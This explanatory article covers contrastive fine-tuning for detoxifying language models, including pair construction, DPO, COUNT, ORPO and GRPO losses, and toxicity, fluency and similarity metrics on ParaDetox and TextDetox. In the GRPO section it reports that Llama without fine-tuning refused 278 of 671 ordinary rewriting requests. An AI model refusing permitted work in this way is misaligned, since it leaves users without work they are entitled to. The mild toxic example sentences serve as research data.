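# Contrastive fine-tuning on toxic and detoxified text: how the pairs are made and what they do to generation quality

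## What a toxic and detoxified pair is, how it trains a model, and how the result is measured

Large language models learn to write by predicting text from the web. Some of that text insults, threatens or demeans people, and the models reproduce it. Detoxification is the general name for methods that make such output rarer. One family of methods, contrastive fine-tuning, continues the training of an existing model on pairs of texts, one toxic and one not, so that the non-toxic text gains probability relative to the toxic one. "Toxic" here means insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene, which in practice comes down to whatever a study's automatic classifier scores above its threshold. A mild pair looks like this:

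- Toxic: "The essay is total garbage."
- Non-toxic: "The essay should be improved."

This is a rewrite pair, which consists of a toxic sentence and a non-toxic sentence with the same intended meaning. The meanings rarely match perfectly. "Total garbage" is harsher than "should be improved", so this rewrite loses some of the criticism along with the insult.

A continuation pair is a prompt with two continuations, one toxic and one non-toxic. After "I asked the clerk about my refund, and he", the toxic continuation might be "told me to shut up, the stupid clown" and the non-toxic one "said it would arrive within a week". Both fit the prompt, but they report different events, since the continuations in a pair need not share a meaning. Unlike the two sentences about the essay, which differ mostly in tone, these continuations also differ in content and nearly every word. A model trained to favor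 the polite one may therefore also learn to favor features unrelated to politeness.

### Cleaning a sentence and continuing a prompt

These pairs serve two tasks. One is to train a rewriter, a model that turns a toxic sentence into a clean one. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to write training data for such a model, which was meant as an alternative to deleting harmful messages. One of their pairs turns "so why would anyone believe this moron?" into "so why would anyone believe this person?". Workers could decline to rewrite a sentence whose content was itself the insult, because removing the offense would change the meaning. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), a public competition in 15 languages, likewise covers rude or obscene wording around some neutral content worth keeping, and excludes sarcasm and plain hatred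 of a group.

The other task is to train a general model to continue any prompt without producing toxic text. The continuation only has to suit the prompt, because there is no source sentence whose meaning it must preserve. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used 24,576 English continuation pairs for this task. Rewrite pairs can also be used for it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, trained general chat models on pairs made of a model's own toxic output and the same model's revision of it.

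### Training on the good text, against the bad text, and on both

Some notation helps from here on. Let $x$ be the text that the model receives, which is the toxic sentence for a rewriter and the prompt for a general model. Let $y_w$ be the chosen text, the one that training should make relatively more likely, and $y_l$ the rejected text (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

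$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only $-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. This uses both halves of the pair when training a rewriter, which takes the toxic sentence as input and the clean one as target, but only the non-toxic text when training a general model. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested the second case by further training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on non-toxic web documents. They then had it complete harmless half-sentences, 25 times each. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion for 48% of these prompts, and the retrained model did so for 23%. With toxic prompts, the figure fell from 88% to 59%. These are substantial reductions for a simple method, but a lot of toxicity remains. One plausible reason is that nothing in the loss directly penalizes toxic text, so toxic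 continuations lose probability only because all the probabilities have to sum to one.

Unlikelihood training adds a push in the other direction. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a loss for any token $c$ that the model should avoid at a given position:

$$-\log\left(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives $c$ a probability of 0.5, this loss is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01 it is 0.01. Welleck and colleagues multiplied the term by a weight $\alpha$ and added it to the ordinary loss to reduce repetition. In continuations from a standard model that always took the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences were repeats, against 0.5% in human text, so they penalized tokens that had already appeared. The same method can also be used for detoxification by penalizing tokens from the rejected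 text. But most words in a toxic sentence are harmless, and a penalty on every token of "The essay is total garbage" also falls on "the", "essay" and "is".

Once the bad text is already improbable, the loss term above is close to zero and stops pushing $p$ lower. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a baseline without this limit, which maximizes $\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and minimizes $\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. A log-probability has no lower bound, so the minimization can keep distorting the model long after the rejected text's probability has become negligible. When they asked the resulting model to summarize forum posts, it produced a few relevant words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attributed this to the unconstrained minimization and dropped the baseline from their summarization and dialogue experiments. Such a collapse,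 whether into repetition, fragments or text unrelated to the prompt, is usually called degeneration.

### Direct preference optimization

The method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, direct preference optimization (DPO), also raises the chosen text and lowers the rejected one, but it measures both movements against a fixed point. That fixed point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. The movement of a text $y$ is its log-ratio, the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one:

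$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss on a single pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

and training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs. In these formulas

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to text $y$ after input $x$ (the same quantity as $p_\theta$ above);
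- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same text;
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1;
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

The log-ratio is positive if the text has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely.

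The formula comes out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model $r(x, y)$ to human judgments and then train the language model to maximize the reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, a model $\pi^*$ that shifts the reference model's log-probabilities in proportion to the reward:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

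Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible text. Solving the equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the sum of $\log Z(x)$ and the log-ratio of $y$ under $\pi^*$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both texts, it cancels in the subtraction, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it also needs no separate penalty for drift, because the loss already includes that constraint through the reference model.

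In detoxification there is often no human judge either. The non-toxic text counts as the winner because of how the researchers built the pair.

Suppose, for example, that after some training the chosen text has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected text has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 5. Multiplying it by $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, gives a scaled margin of 0.5, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx -\log 0.622 \approx 0.47$. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

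The size of each update also depends on the margin. The gradient of the loss weights each pair by $\beta$ times $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The second factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in the example and below 0.01 once the gap reaches 50. Pairs that the model already separates widely therefore have little effect on training, whereas the blunt baseline has no such weighting. According to Rafailov and colleagues, removing this weight can make the model degenerate. With a larger $\beta$, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ falls faster as the gap grows. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same two log-ratios give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, which leaves less to gain from moving further from the reference.

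The formula has two limits. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so it can fall even while both texts become less likely. It also uses only the probabilities of texts. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this second point and proposes a rival method that tries to remove the internal features that distinguish toxic from non-toxic sequences.

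### Counting toxic output

To test a general model, researchers need prompts that are likely to bring out toxicity. Many take them from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset by Gehman and colleagues of 100,000 sentence openings from English web text, about 22,000 of which are themselves toxic. The other common source is *ToxiGen*. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built it to improve toxicity classifiers, using the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. Because 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs, researchers can use them to test for subtler hostility.

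A classifier then scores what the model writes. In most of these studies it is the Perspective API, a Google service that returns a number from 0 to 1. Google defines a toxic comment as one whose rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability and treat text above 0.5 as toxic. They sample 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and later studies have largely kept to this setup. Three summary numbers come out of it:

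- Average toxicity is the mean score of all the continuations.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches the threshold.

Average toxicity, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability can look very different for the same model. If a prompt has 24 continuations that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.80, the average is 0.08, the maximum is 0.80, and the prompt counts in full toward toxicity probability. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is about 40%. Li and colleagues report that mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, had an average toxicity of 0.121 before any detoxification, an expected maximum of 0.502 and a toxicity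 probability of 46.8%.

Metrics with similar names can also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues report a "toxic ratio", the share of all outputs that score above 0.5. The "toxic rate" in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. This is the same metric as toxicity probability, and it will usually be much higher than the toxic ratio.

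The central difficulty in judging a detoxified model is that these toxicity scores don't measure whether the output means anything. A model that answers every prompt with "when when when" would score at or near zero for toxicity. So would a rewriter that turned every insult into "Thank you for your message". A low toxicity score is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the text is still fluent and, for a rewriter, still says what the source said. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which aggressive control can damage fluency or meaning, while cautious control can leave subtle toxicity in place.

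### Fluency and diversity

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Lower values mean more predictable text. The interpretation of a detoxified model's perplexity depends on where the text came from and which model scored it, and studies use "perplexity" for two different tests.

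One test measures the detoxified model's perplexity on human writing. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If perplexity on such a reference corpus rises, the training has damaged the model's general ability to predict language. The other test uses a separate model to measure the perplexity of the detoxified model's output. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* uses GPT-2-XL to score text from the smaller GPT-2-Large, and Li and colleagues use the multilingual model mT5-XL. Output perplexity bears more directly on whether the text reads well. The two measures need not change together, since a model could still predict Wikipedia text well but produce fragments whenever a prompt is hostile.

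Li and colleagues report median output perplexity because models sometimes produce degenerate samples, even before detoxification, with perplexities extreme enough to distort a mean. High perplexity does not always mean bad writing. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports a method whose output perplexity was 109% higher than that of DExperts, an earlier method, but human raters found its fluency at least comparable. The paper attributes most of the increase to incoherent text that the model generated while avoiding toxicity after toxic prompts. Some studies now also use a language model as a judge. In *CausalDetox* (2026), GPT-4o-mini grades each sentence 0 for gibberish, 1 for awkward or unclear, and 2 for fluent.

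A text can also have low perplexity just because it repeats itself, which makes it easy to predict. Studies therefore measure diversity separately with Dist-n, the number of distinct n-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat saw the cat" has five words, three of them distinct, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. It has four two-word sequences, three of them distinct, so its Dist-2 is 0.75. Studies usually report Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, and higher values mean more varied text.

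### Scoring a rewrite

A rewriter starts from a source sentence, so we can measure its semantic fidelity, or how much of the source's meaning the rewrite keeps. The standard measure is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns the source and the rewrite into vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v} / (\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Logacheva and colleagues use an embedding model trained on paraphrases to place sentences with the same meaning close together.

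Their paper combines this with two other scores, a scheme that later work on rewriting has largely followed:

- STA (style transfer accuracy) is the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic.
- SIM is the embedding similarity between source and rewrite.
- FL (fluency) is the share of rewrites that a second classifier, with training on examples of acceptable and unacceptable English, labels acceptable.
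- J (joint score) is the product of the three.

Three crude methods that Logacheva and colleagues included as comparisons show why they multiply. The last row scores the human rewrites.

| Method | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the toxic sentence unchanged | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Delete the swear words | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Fetch an existing non-toxic sentence on a similar subject | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
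| Human rewrite | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Copying the toxic sentence unchanged keeps all of its meaning but removes none of the toxicity. Retrieving a ready-made sentence almost always gives clean and fluent text, but that text is mostly about something else. The human rewrites do not lead on any of the three separate scores, but they score well ahead on J, the product of the three. J is hard to inflate by doing well on only one or two of the scores, because a near-zero value for any of them makes J low.

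The combined score depends on whether the metrics are multiplied before or after averaging. Suppose one fluent rewrite copies its toxic source (STA 0, SIM 1) and another is clean but unrelated to its source (STA 1, SIM 0). Averaging each metric first gives 0.5 for both and a product of 0.25, even though neither rewrite is useful. Multiplying within each sentence and then averaging gives 0. PAN's competition, *SynthDetoxM* (2025) and *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) all multiply before averaging.

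Researchers have also changed how they measure the components of J, partly because no automatic method is yet generally accepted as a substitute for human judgment. *SynthDetoxM* measures FL by how many character sequences the rewrite shares with a human-written one, rather than by grammar. PAN's 2025 edition measures FL with xCOMET, a machine-translation metric, and also compares rewrites with human versions for STA and SIM. Zhang and colleagues use a grammar classifier for FL but define J as the cube root of the product, which would give much higher numbers. Yet two of the three J values they print equal the plain product. For their own rewrites of ToxiGen material, they report 0.7733, which is 0.7851 × 1.0000 × 0.9850; the cube root would be about 0.92. Comparing J scores from different papers is therefore of little use unless the papers used the same formula and the same classifiers.

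## ParaDetox: pairs written by people, and contrastive training of rewriting models

Toxic sentences are easy to find online, but almost nobody posts a polite version next to them. Logacheva and colleagues therefore paid people to write the missing half, through the crowdsourcing platform Yandex.Toloka. They took 7,000 sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw, a public collection of comments with toxicity labels. They kept to sentences of 5 to 20 tokens that a classifier rated as toxic with a confidence above 0.8. The work consisted of three tasks:

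1. Rewriting: three workers each tried to remove the offense from a sentence while keeping its meaning, or marked the sentence as impossible to rewrite.
2. Checking meaning: workers compared each rewrite with its source and judged whether the two meant nearly the same thing.
3. Checking toxicity: workers read the rewrites that had passed the second task and judged whether any insults or swear words remained.

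Three to five people labeled each item in the two checks, and Logacheva and colleagues discarded any result with a confidence of 90% or less. Workers earned money only for rewrites that passed both checks, or for declining to rewrite a sentence that at least one other worker had also declined.

Workers produced at least one acceptable rewrite for 12,610 of the 21,000 toxic sentences, for a total of 20,437 rewrites. The dataset cost $811.55, or about seven cents per rewritten sentence. Workers successfully rewrote 4,947 sentences from Reddit and 4,609 from Twitter, but only 3,054 from Jigsaw. Common swear words account for more than a fifth of the edits to Reddit and Twitter sentences and about 3% of the edits to Jigsaw sentences, so the Jigsaw insults were probably harder to separate from the message. ParaDetox therefore overrepresents toxicity that is easy to remove.

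### Small edits and their effect on the scores

The workers mostly changed as little as possible, although nobody told them to. They made 1.36 changes per sentence on average, where a change is the deletion, insertion or replacement of a word or a run of adjacent words. The average length fell from 12.1 to 10.4 tokens. The payment rules may have encouraged this, since a small edit is quick to write and likely to pass the meaning check. Some edits had nothing to do with toxicity. Workers fixed typos and punctuation, and a few replaced neutral words such as "dead" with euphemisms.

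A model trained on such pairs learns to leave most of a sentence unchanged, which keeps SIM high. Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a model that reads a whole sentence and then writes a new one token by token. On 671 test sentences, it scored 0.89 for STA, 0.86 for SIM and 0.89 for FL, with a J of 0.68. Human rewrites of the same sentences had a SIM of only 0.77, so the model stayed closer to the originals than people did. Small edits also keep most of the original grammar and punctuation, including the mistakes, so FL largely depends on the original post. The unedited toxic sentences score 0.91 for FL, and a model that changes one or two words will usually score close to that.

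BART did better with human judges than on the automatic J score. Six researchers assessed 200 test sentences and found 76% of BART's rewrites acceptable on all three criteria. Two older methods had a J of 0.62, not far below BART's, but the judges accepted only 37% of one method's rewrites and 15% of the other's. Both methods were trained without pairs, and the judges mostly faulted them for changing the meaning.

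The way the pairs were made mattered more than their number. With only 1,000 ParaDetox pairs, BART reached a J of 0.62. Logacheva and colleagues also searched ParaNMT, a huge collection of machine-translated paraphrases, for pairs with one toxic and one neutral sentence. Training on 500,000 of these pairs, chosen automatically, gave a J of 0.48, while training on 1,393 that crowd workers had checked gave 0.55.

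### Why a rewriter copies its input

The most common failure of a plain rewriter is to return the toxic sentence unchanged, or nearly so. This is largely because BART was originally trained to reconstruct damaged text. Before fine-tuning on pairs, BART has a SIM of 0.99 and an STA of 0.01 on the ParaDetox test set, which means it copies its input.

Fine-tuning on small edits only partly stops a model from copying its input. When the target for "so why would anyone believe this moron?" is the same sentence ending in "person", the ordinary loss rewards copying on six words out of seven and corrects it on one. Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues (2023) show the result in *COUNT*. Among their examples, a conventionally trained BART returned "thank you, for acknowledging your own stupidity!" word for word.

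Unlikelihood training with the toxic source $x$ as the rejected text penalizes $p_\theta(x \mid x)$, the probability that the model copies $x$ unchanged. This also lowers the probability of the harmless words in $x$, most of which a good rewrite needs. In addition, the penalty depends only on the absolute probability of the copy. If the copy has a probability of 0.01 and the rewrite 0.001, the penalty is only 0.01 and has almost no effect on training, although the model is ten times as likely to copy $x$ as to produce the rewrite.

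### COUNT: comparing the rewrite with the copy

Abdollah Pour and colleagues replaced this penalty with one that compares the two texts directly. With $y_w$ for the human rewrite, their contrastive unlikelihood loss (COUNT) is

$$\ell_{\text{COUNT}} = -\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + p_\theta(x \mid x)}$$

In the example above, this loss is about 2.4, so training still pushes the model strongly toward the rewrite. This push weakens only as the rewrite becomes much more probable than the copy, and it does not stop at a fixed margin.

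To show why the shared words escape the penalty, Abdollah Pour and colleagues split each probability into two factors. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the content that both sentences share, $p_n$ that of the non-toxic wording in the rewrite, and $p_t$ that of the toxic wording in the source. Then

$$\frac{p_c\, p_n}{p_c\, p_n + p_c\, p_t} = \frac{p_n}{p_n + p_t}$$

and the shared factor drops out. In a real model the cancellation is exact only up to the first word that differs. After that, the same words follow different beginnings and can have different probabilities. Most ParaDetox pairs differ in only one or two places, though, so the approximation should be reasonable for them.

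COUNT is also a close relative of DPO. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ turns the loss into

$$\ell_{\text{COUNT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log p_\theta(x \mid x)\big)$$

which is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and without the reference model. Like DPO, it could fall while both texts become less likely. Abdollah Pour and colleagues guard against this by adding it, with a weight $\alpha$, to the ordinary loss on the rewrite:

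$$\ell_{\text{total}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{COUNT}}$$

They compared the three ways of training BART on ParaDetox and on APPDIA, a set of nearly 2,000 Reddit comments that sociolinguists had rewritten.

| Data | Training loss | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| ParaDetox | Ordinary + unlikelihood | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
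| ParaDetox | Ordinary + COUNT | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| APPDIA | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| APPDIA | Ordinary + unlikelihood | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| APPDIA | Ordinary + COUNT | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

COUNT's gain on ParaDetox is real but small. Its J is 0.74, compared with the 0.68 that Logacheva and colleagues reported for BART, but training with the ordinary loss already achieved half of that improvement. On the validation data, which Abdollah Pour and colleagues used to choose $\alpha$, the best J was 0.710 with COUNT and 0.701 with unlikelihood, a much narrower gap than on the test set.

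The effect on toxicity is larger on APPDIA, where STA rises from 0.69 to 0.85 and both SIM and FL fall. Abdollah Pour and colleagues consider the lower SIM reasonable, because these comments need heavier rewriting and SIM compares the output with the toxic original. The advantage over unlikelihood is less clear here, despite the higher J, because multiplying the three average scores gives 0.67 for both methods. The whole gap in J comes from how the scores combine within individual sentences. A different model, T5, had also reached a J of 0.70 on APPDIA in earlier work.

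In the examples, COUNT's extra pressure turns "your own stupidity" into "your own misinformedness", which is clumsy but faithful. It also turns a remark that calls someone a loser into "What a person", which is non-toxic and grammatical but nearly meaningless. Abdollah Pour and colleagues warn that automatic metrics are likely to miss this vagueness, and some human evaluators may too.

Prompting a larger model can do as well as either loss. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the ParaDetox test sentences. Without examples, it scored 0.97 for STA but 0.74 for SIM and 0.70 for J. Adding ten similar ParaDetox pairs to the prompt raised SIM to 0.87 and J to 0.77, slightly above COUNT. In that experiment, the human pairs helped mainly by showing the model how little to change.

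### Preference training in the TextDetox competitions

Both ParaDetox and these experiments are in English. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that extended the task to nine languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Amharic. The organizers used an adapted version of the ParaDetox procedure to collect 1,000 human-written pairs for each language. They released 400 of these and withheld the rewrites of the other 600 for testing. Only English and Russian had large training sets from earlier work.

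A team called SmurfCat won the automatic evaluation, and *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024) describes its method. The team machine-translated the English pairs and found that many neutral sentences came out toxic and many toxic ones neutral. After filtering, they had 40,500 translated pairs, which they combined with 34,400 human-written ones to fine-tune mT0-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters.

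Rykov and colleagues then applied odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which, like COUNT, needs no reference model. ORPO adds a term to the ordinary loss that widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected text, using log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where COUNT uses log-probabilities. They built the pairs from the model's own outputs. The model generated several rewrites of each toxic sentence in the competition's test set, and they scored each rewrite by multiplying a similarity score by a non-toxicity score. The best rewrite became the chosen text and the others became rejected texts.

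As a result, the rejected texts were often not toxic. In one published pair, the two rewrites are identical except that the rejected one lacks the first word, "She". In another, the chosen text is "Nate is just not good, ignore him" and the rejected one is "Nat is just a bad person, ignore him". The original sentence was about Nat, so the chosen text has the wrong name.

ORPO raised the average J from 0.515 to 0.523, with a small gain in each of the nine languages. Even without ORPO, the model was well ahead of the next team, which scored 0.465. The gain is also hard to interpret, because the similarity model and toxicity classifier used to rank the pairs also computed two of the competition's three metrics. Dementieva and colleagues caution that some teams tuned their systems to the public leaderboard and may have overfitted. When Pesaranghader and colleagues generated rewrites with many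 different prompts and kept whichever had the highest J, their own J rose from 0.77 to 0.89, which gives an idea of how much selecting by the metric can raise scores.

The final ranking used human judgments of 100 sentences per language. SmurfCat came second with 0.74, behind a team that scored 0.77 and mostly prompted a version of Llama 3 modified not to refuse the task. That team's system had an automatic score of only 0.431. The judges did not assess SmurfCat's model without ORPO, so there is no direct evidence that readers would have noticed the difference.

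Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) added six languages, including Japanese, Hebrew and Tatar. Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025), in *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, trained their entry with a different kind of contrastive loss, which pulls the model's internal representation of a toxic sentence toward that of its clean rewrite and away from those of unrelated sentences. They combined it with a second new loss that trains the model to spot toxic tokens. On Russian, the two together raised STA from 0.59 to 0.93 and lowered SIM from 0.81 to 0.72. The token-spotting loss accounted for nearly all of the gain in J. Across all 15 languages, the combination did worse than ordinary training, with an average J of 0.434 against 0.477.

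Voronin and colleagues therefore dropped both additions and continued training SmurfCat's published ORPO model with ordinary fine-tuning on new pairs, many of them machine-written, which made it worse. They suspect that the fine-tuning undid the effect of ORPO, but they did not test this, and noise in the new pairs could also explain the drop. Their entry averaged 0.512 on the six new languages. Returning every toxic sentence unchanged scored 0.482 under the 2025 metrics, so a mid-table J in that competition is weak evidence that a system detoxifies.

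Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, report first place in the automatic evaluation with a model trained on the ordinary loss rather than a contrastive one. It placed first both for languages with human pairs and for those without. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, on about 18,000 pairs and put three similar examples in each prompt. J ranged from 0.80 for French to 0.45 for Amharic. For each sentence, their system generated three rewrites and kept the one with the highest J against a human rewrite, but no human rewrite would be available in real use.

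### Reinforcement learning with a fifth of the pairs

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, tried to reduce the number of human-written pairs needed for training. They first fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs, leaving out any pair whose two sentences had an embedding similarity below 0.5. They then trained the models on the toxic sentences without the human rewrites, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

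For each toxic sentence $s$, the model writes four candidates. Each candidate $o$ receives a reward

$$R(s, o) = \lambda \cdot \text{NonToxic}(o) + \text{Sim}(s, o)$$

where NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the text is clean, Sim is the embedding similarity to the source, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the four candidates and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes a candidate more or less likely. With $\lambda = 1$ and made-up scores, it works like this for "The essay is total garbage.":

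| Candidate | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay is total garbage. | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.69 |
| The essay is rubbish. | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.50 |
| The essay should be improved. | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.70 | +1.73 |
| Thank you for your message. | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 | −0.54 |

The model becomes less likely to copy the input or produce empty politeness. Training now contrasts the model's own attempts, as in SmurfCat's ORPO pairs, but the model generates new candidates throughout training. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for diverging from the model produced by the first stage limit how far it can drift.

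A team in the 2024 competition had already trained Mistral-7B with a related method, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, although Yu and colleagues call their work the first use of reinforcement learning for rewriting toxic text. Human judges gave the Mistral model's English rewrites 0.89, level with the human-written ones.

The table below shows the main results on the ParaDetox test set. It includes two systems from earlier work. DetoxLLM was trained on rewrites by ChatGPT, and YOPO adapts T5 to ParaDetox through a learned prompt.

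| System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.955 | 0.773 | 0.882 | 0.654 |
| DetoxLLM | 0.954 | 0.592 | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| YOPO | 0.823 | 0.894 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| BART, all pairs | 0.872 | 0.867 | 0.891 | 0.664 |
| Llama, all pairs | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.654 |
| Llama, 20% of pairs + GRPO | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.884 | 0.696 |
| Qwen, all pairs | 0.903 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.669 |
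| Qwen, 20% of pairs + GRPO | 0.937 | 0.839 | 0.873 | 0.683 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that strong detoxification often reduces fidelity to the original text. DetoxLLM matches the human rewrites on STA but has by far the lowest SIM, while YOPO keeps the most meaning but leaves the most toxicity. COUNT on APPDIA and GPT-3.5 without examples show the same pattern. GRPO reduced this tradeoff. It raised Llama's STA by 0.10 compared with ordinary training on all the pairs and barely changed its SIM.

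They also find that fluency (FL) is near its ceiling for every system and no longer distinguishes the good ones from the rest. No system in the table scores more than about 0.01 below the human rewrites. The remaining differences seem to reflect how much of the sentence a system replaces. DetoxLLM rewrites whole sentences in tidy prose and scores 0.976, whereas systems that make small edits keep the original post's grammar. However, Llama's FL fell from 0.931 to 0.884 under GRPO, whose reward has no fluency term.

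The gains in J over ordinary training are 0.042 for Llama and 0.014 for Qwen. Qwen's gain is small, given that changing the share of pairs in the first stage between 10% and 40% moved Llama's J by up to 0.023. COUNT's J of 0.74 is higher than either GRPO model's, but the absolute numbers aren't safely comparable because the ordinary BART baseline also differs between the two papers (0.71 against 0.66). The saving in human work may also be smaller than 80%. Yu and colleagues trained the classifier in the reward on "the training set", and if that means ParaDetox, the classifier's clean examples were presumably human rewrites.

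The first stage was still necessary. Without any fine-tuning, Llama refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test sentences. After GRPO alone, it refused 99, and its J was 0.53.

The stronger evidence for GRPO comes from datasets unlike ParaDetox. On the DetoxLLM test set, Qwen's J was 0.41 after ordinary training on all the pairs and 0.52 after GRPO. On a second outside dataset, it rose from 0.66 to 0.71. Even with GRPO, Qwen's STA on the DetoxLLM set was only 0.74, so about a quarter of its outputs still counted as toxic. Yu and colleagues blame the usernames, links and emojis in that data. They also report that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly, mainly because the training set has few examples of it.

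## Pairs written by language models: which half can be synthetic

Human rewrites are slow to collect, and hardly any exist for most languages. A language model can instead write a clean version of a toxic sentence that a person posted, or a toxic version of a harmless sentence. The choice matters because a rewriter in real use has to handle insults that people wrote. It still trains on real insults if only the clean half is synthetic, though it also picks up the language model's way of rewriting them. If the toxic half is synthetic, it has to generalize from machine-written insults to human ones.

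### Human insults with machine-written rewrites

DetoxLLM, which Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) trained on ChatGPT's rewrites, rewrites whole sentences because ChatGPT tends to do so. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of the DetoxLLM data. ChatGPT's rewrites score 0.97 for style transfer accuracy (STA) and 0.98 for fluency (FL), but only 0.45 for similarity to the original text (SIM). DetoxLLM's own SIM on the same texts is 0.49. The BART model trained on ParaDetox also follows the habits of whoever wrote its training pairs. It has a SIM of 0.84 on this sample, but 41% of its outputs still count as toxic.

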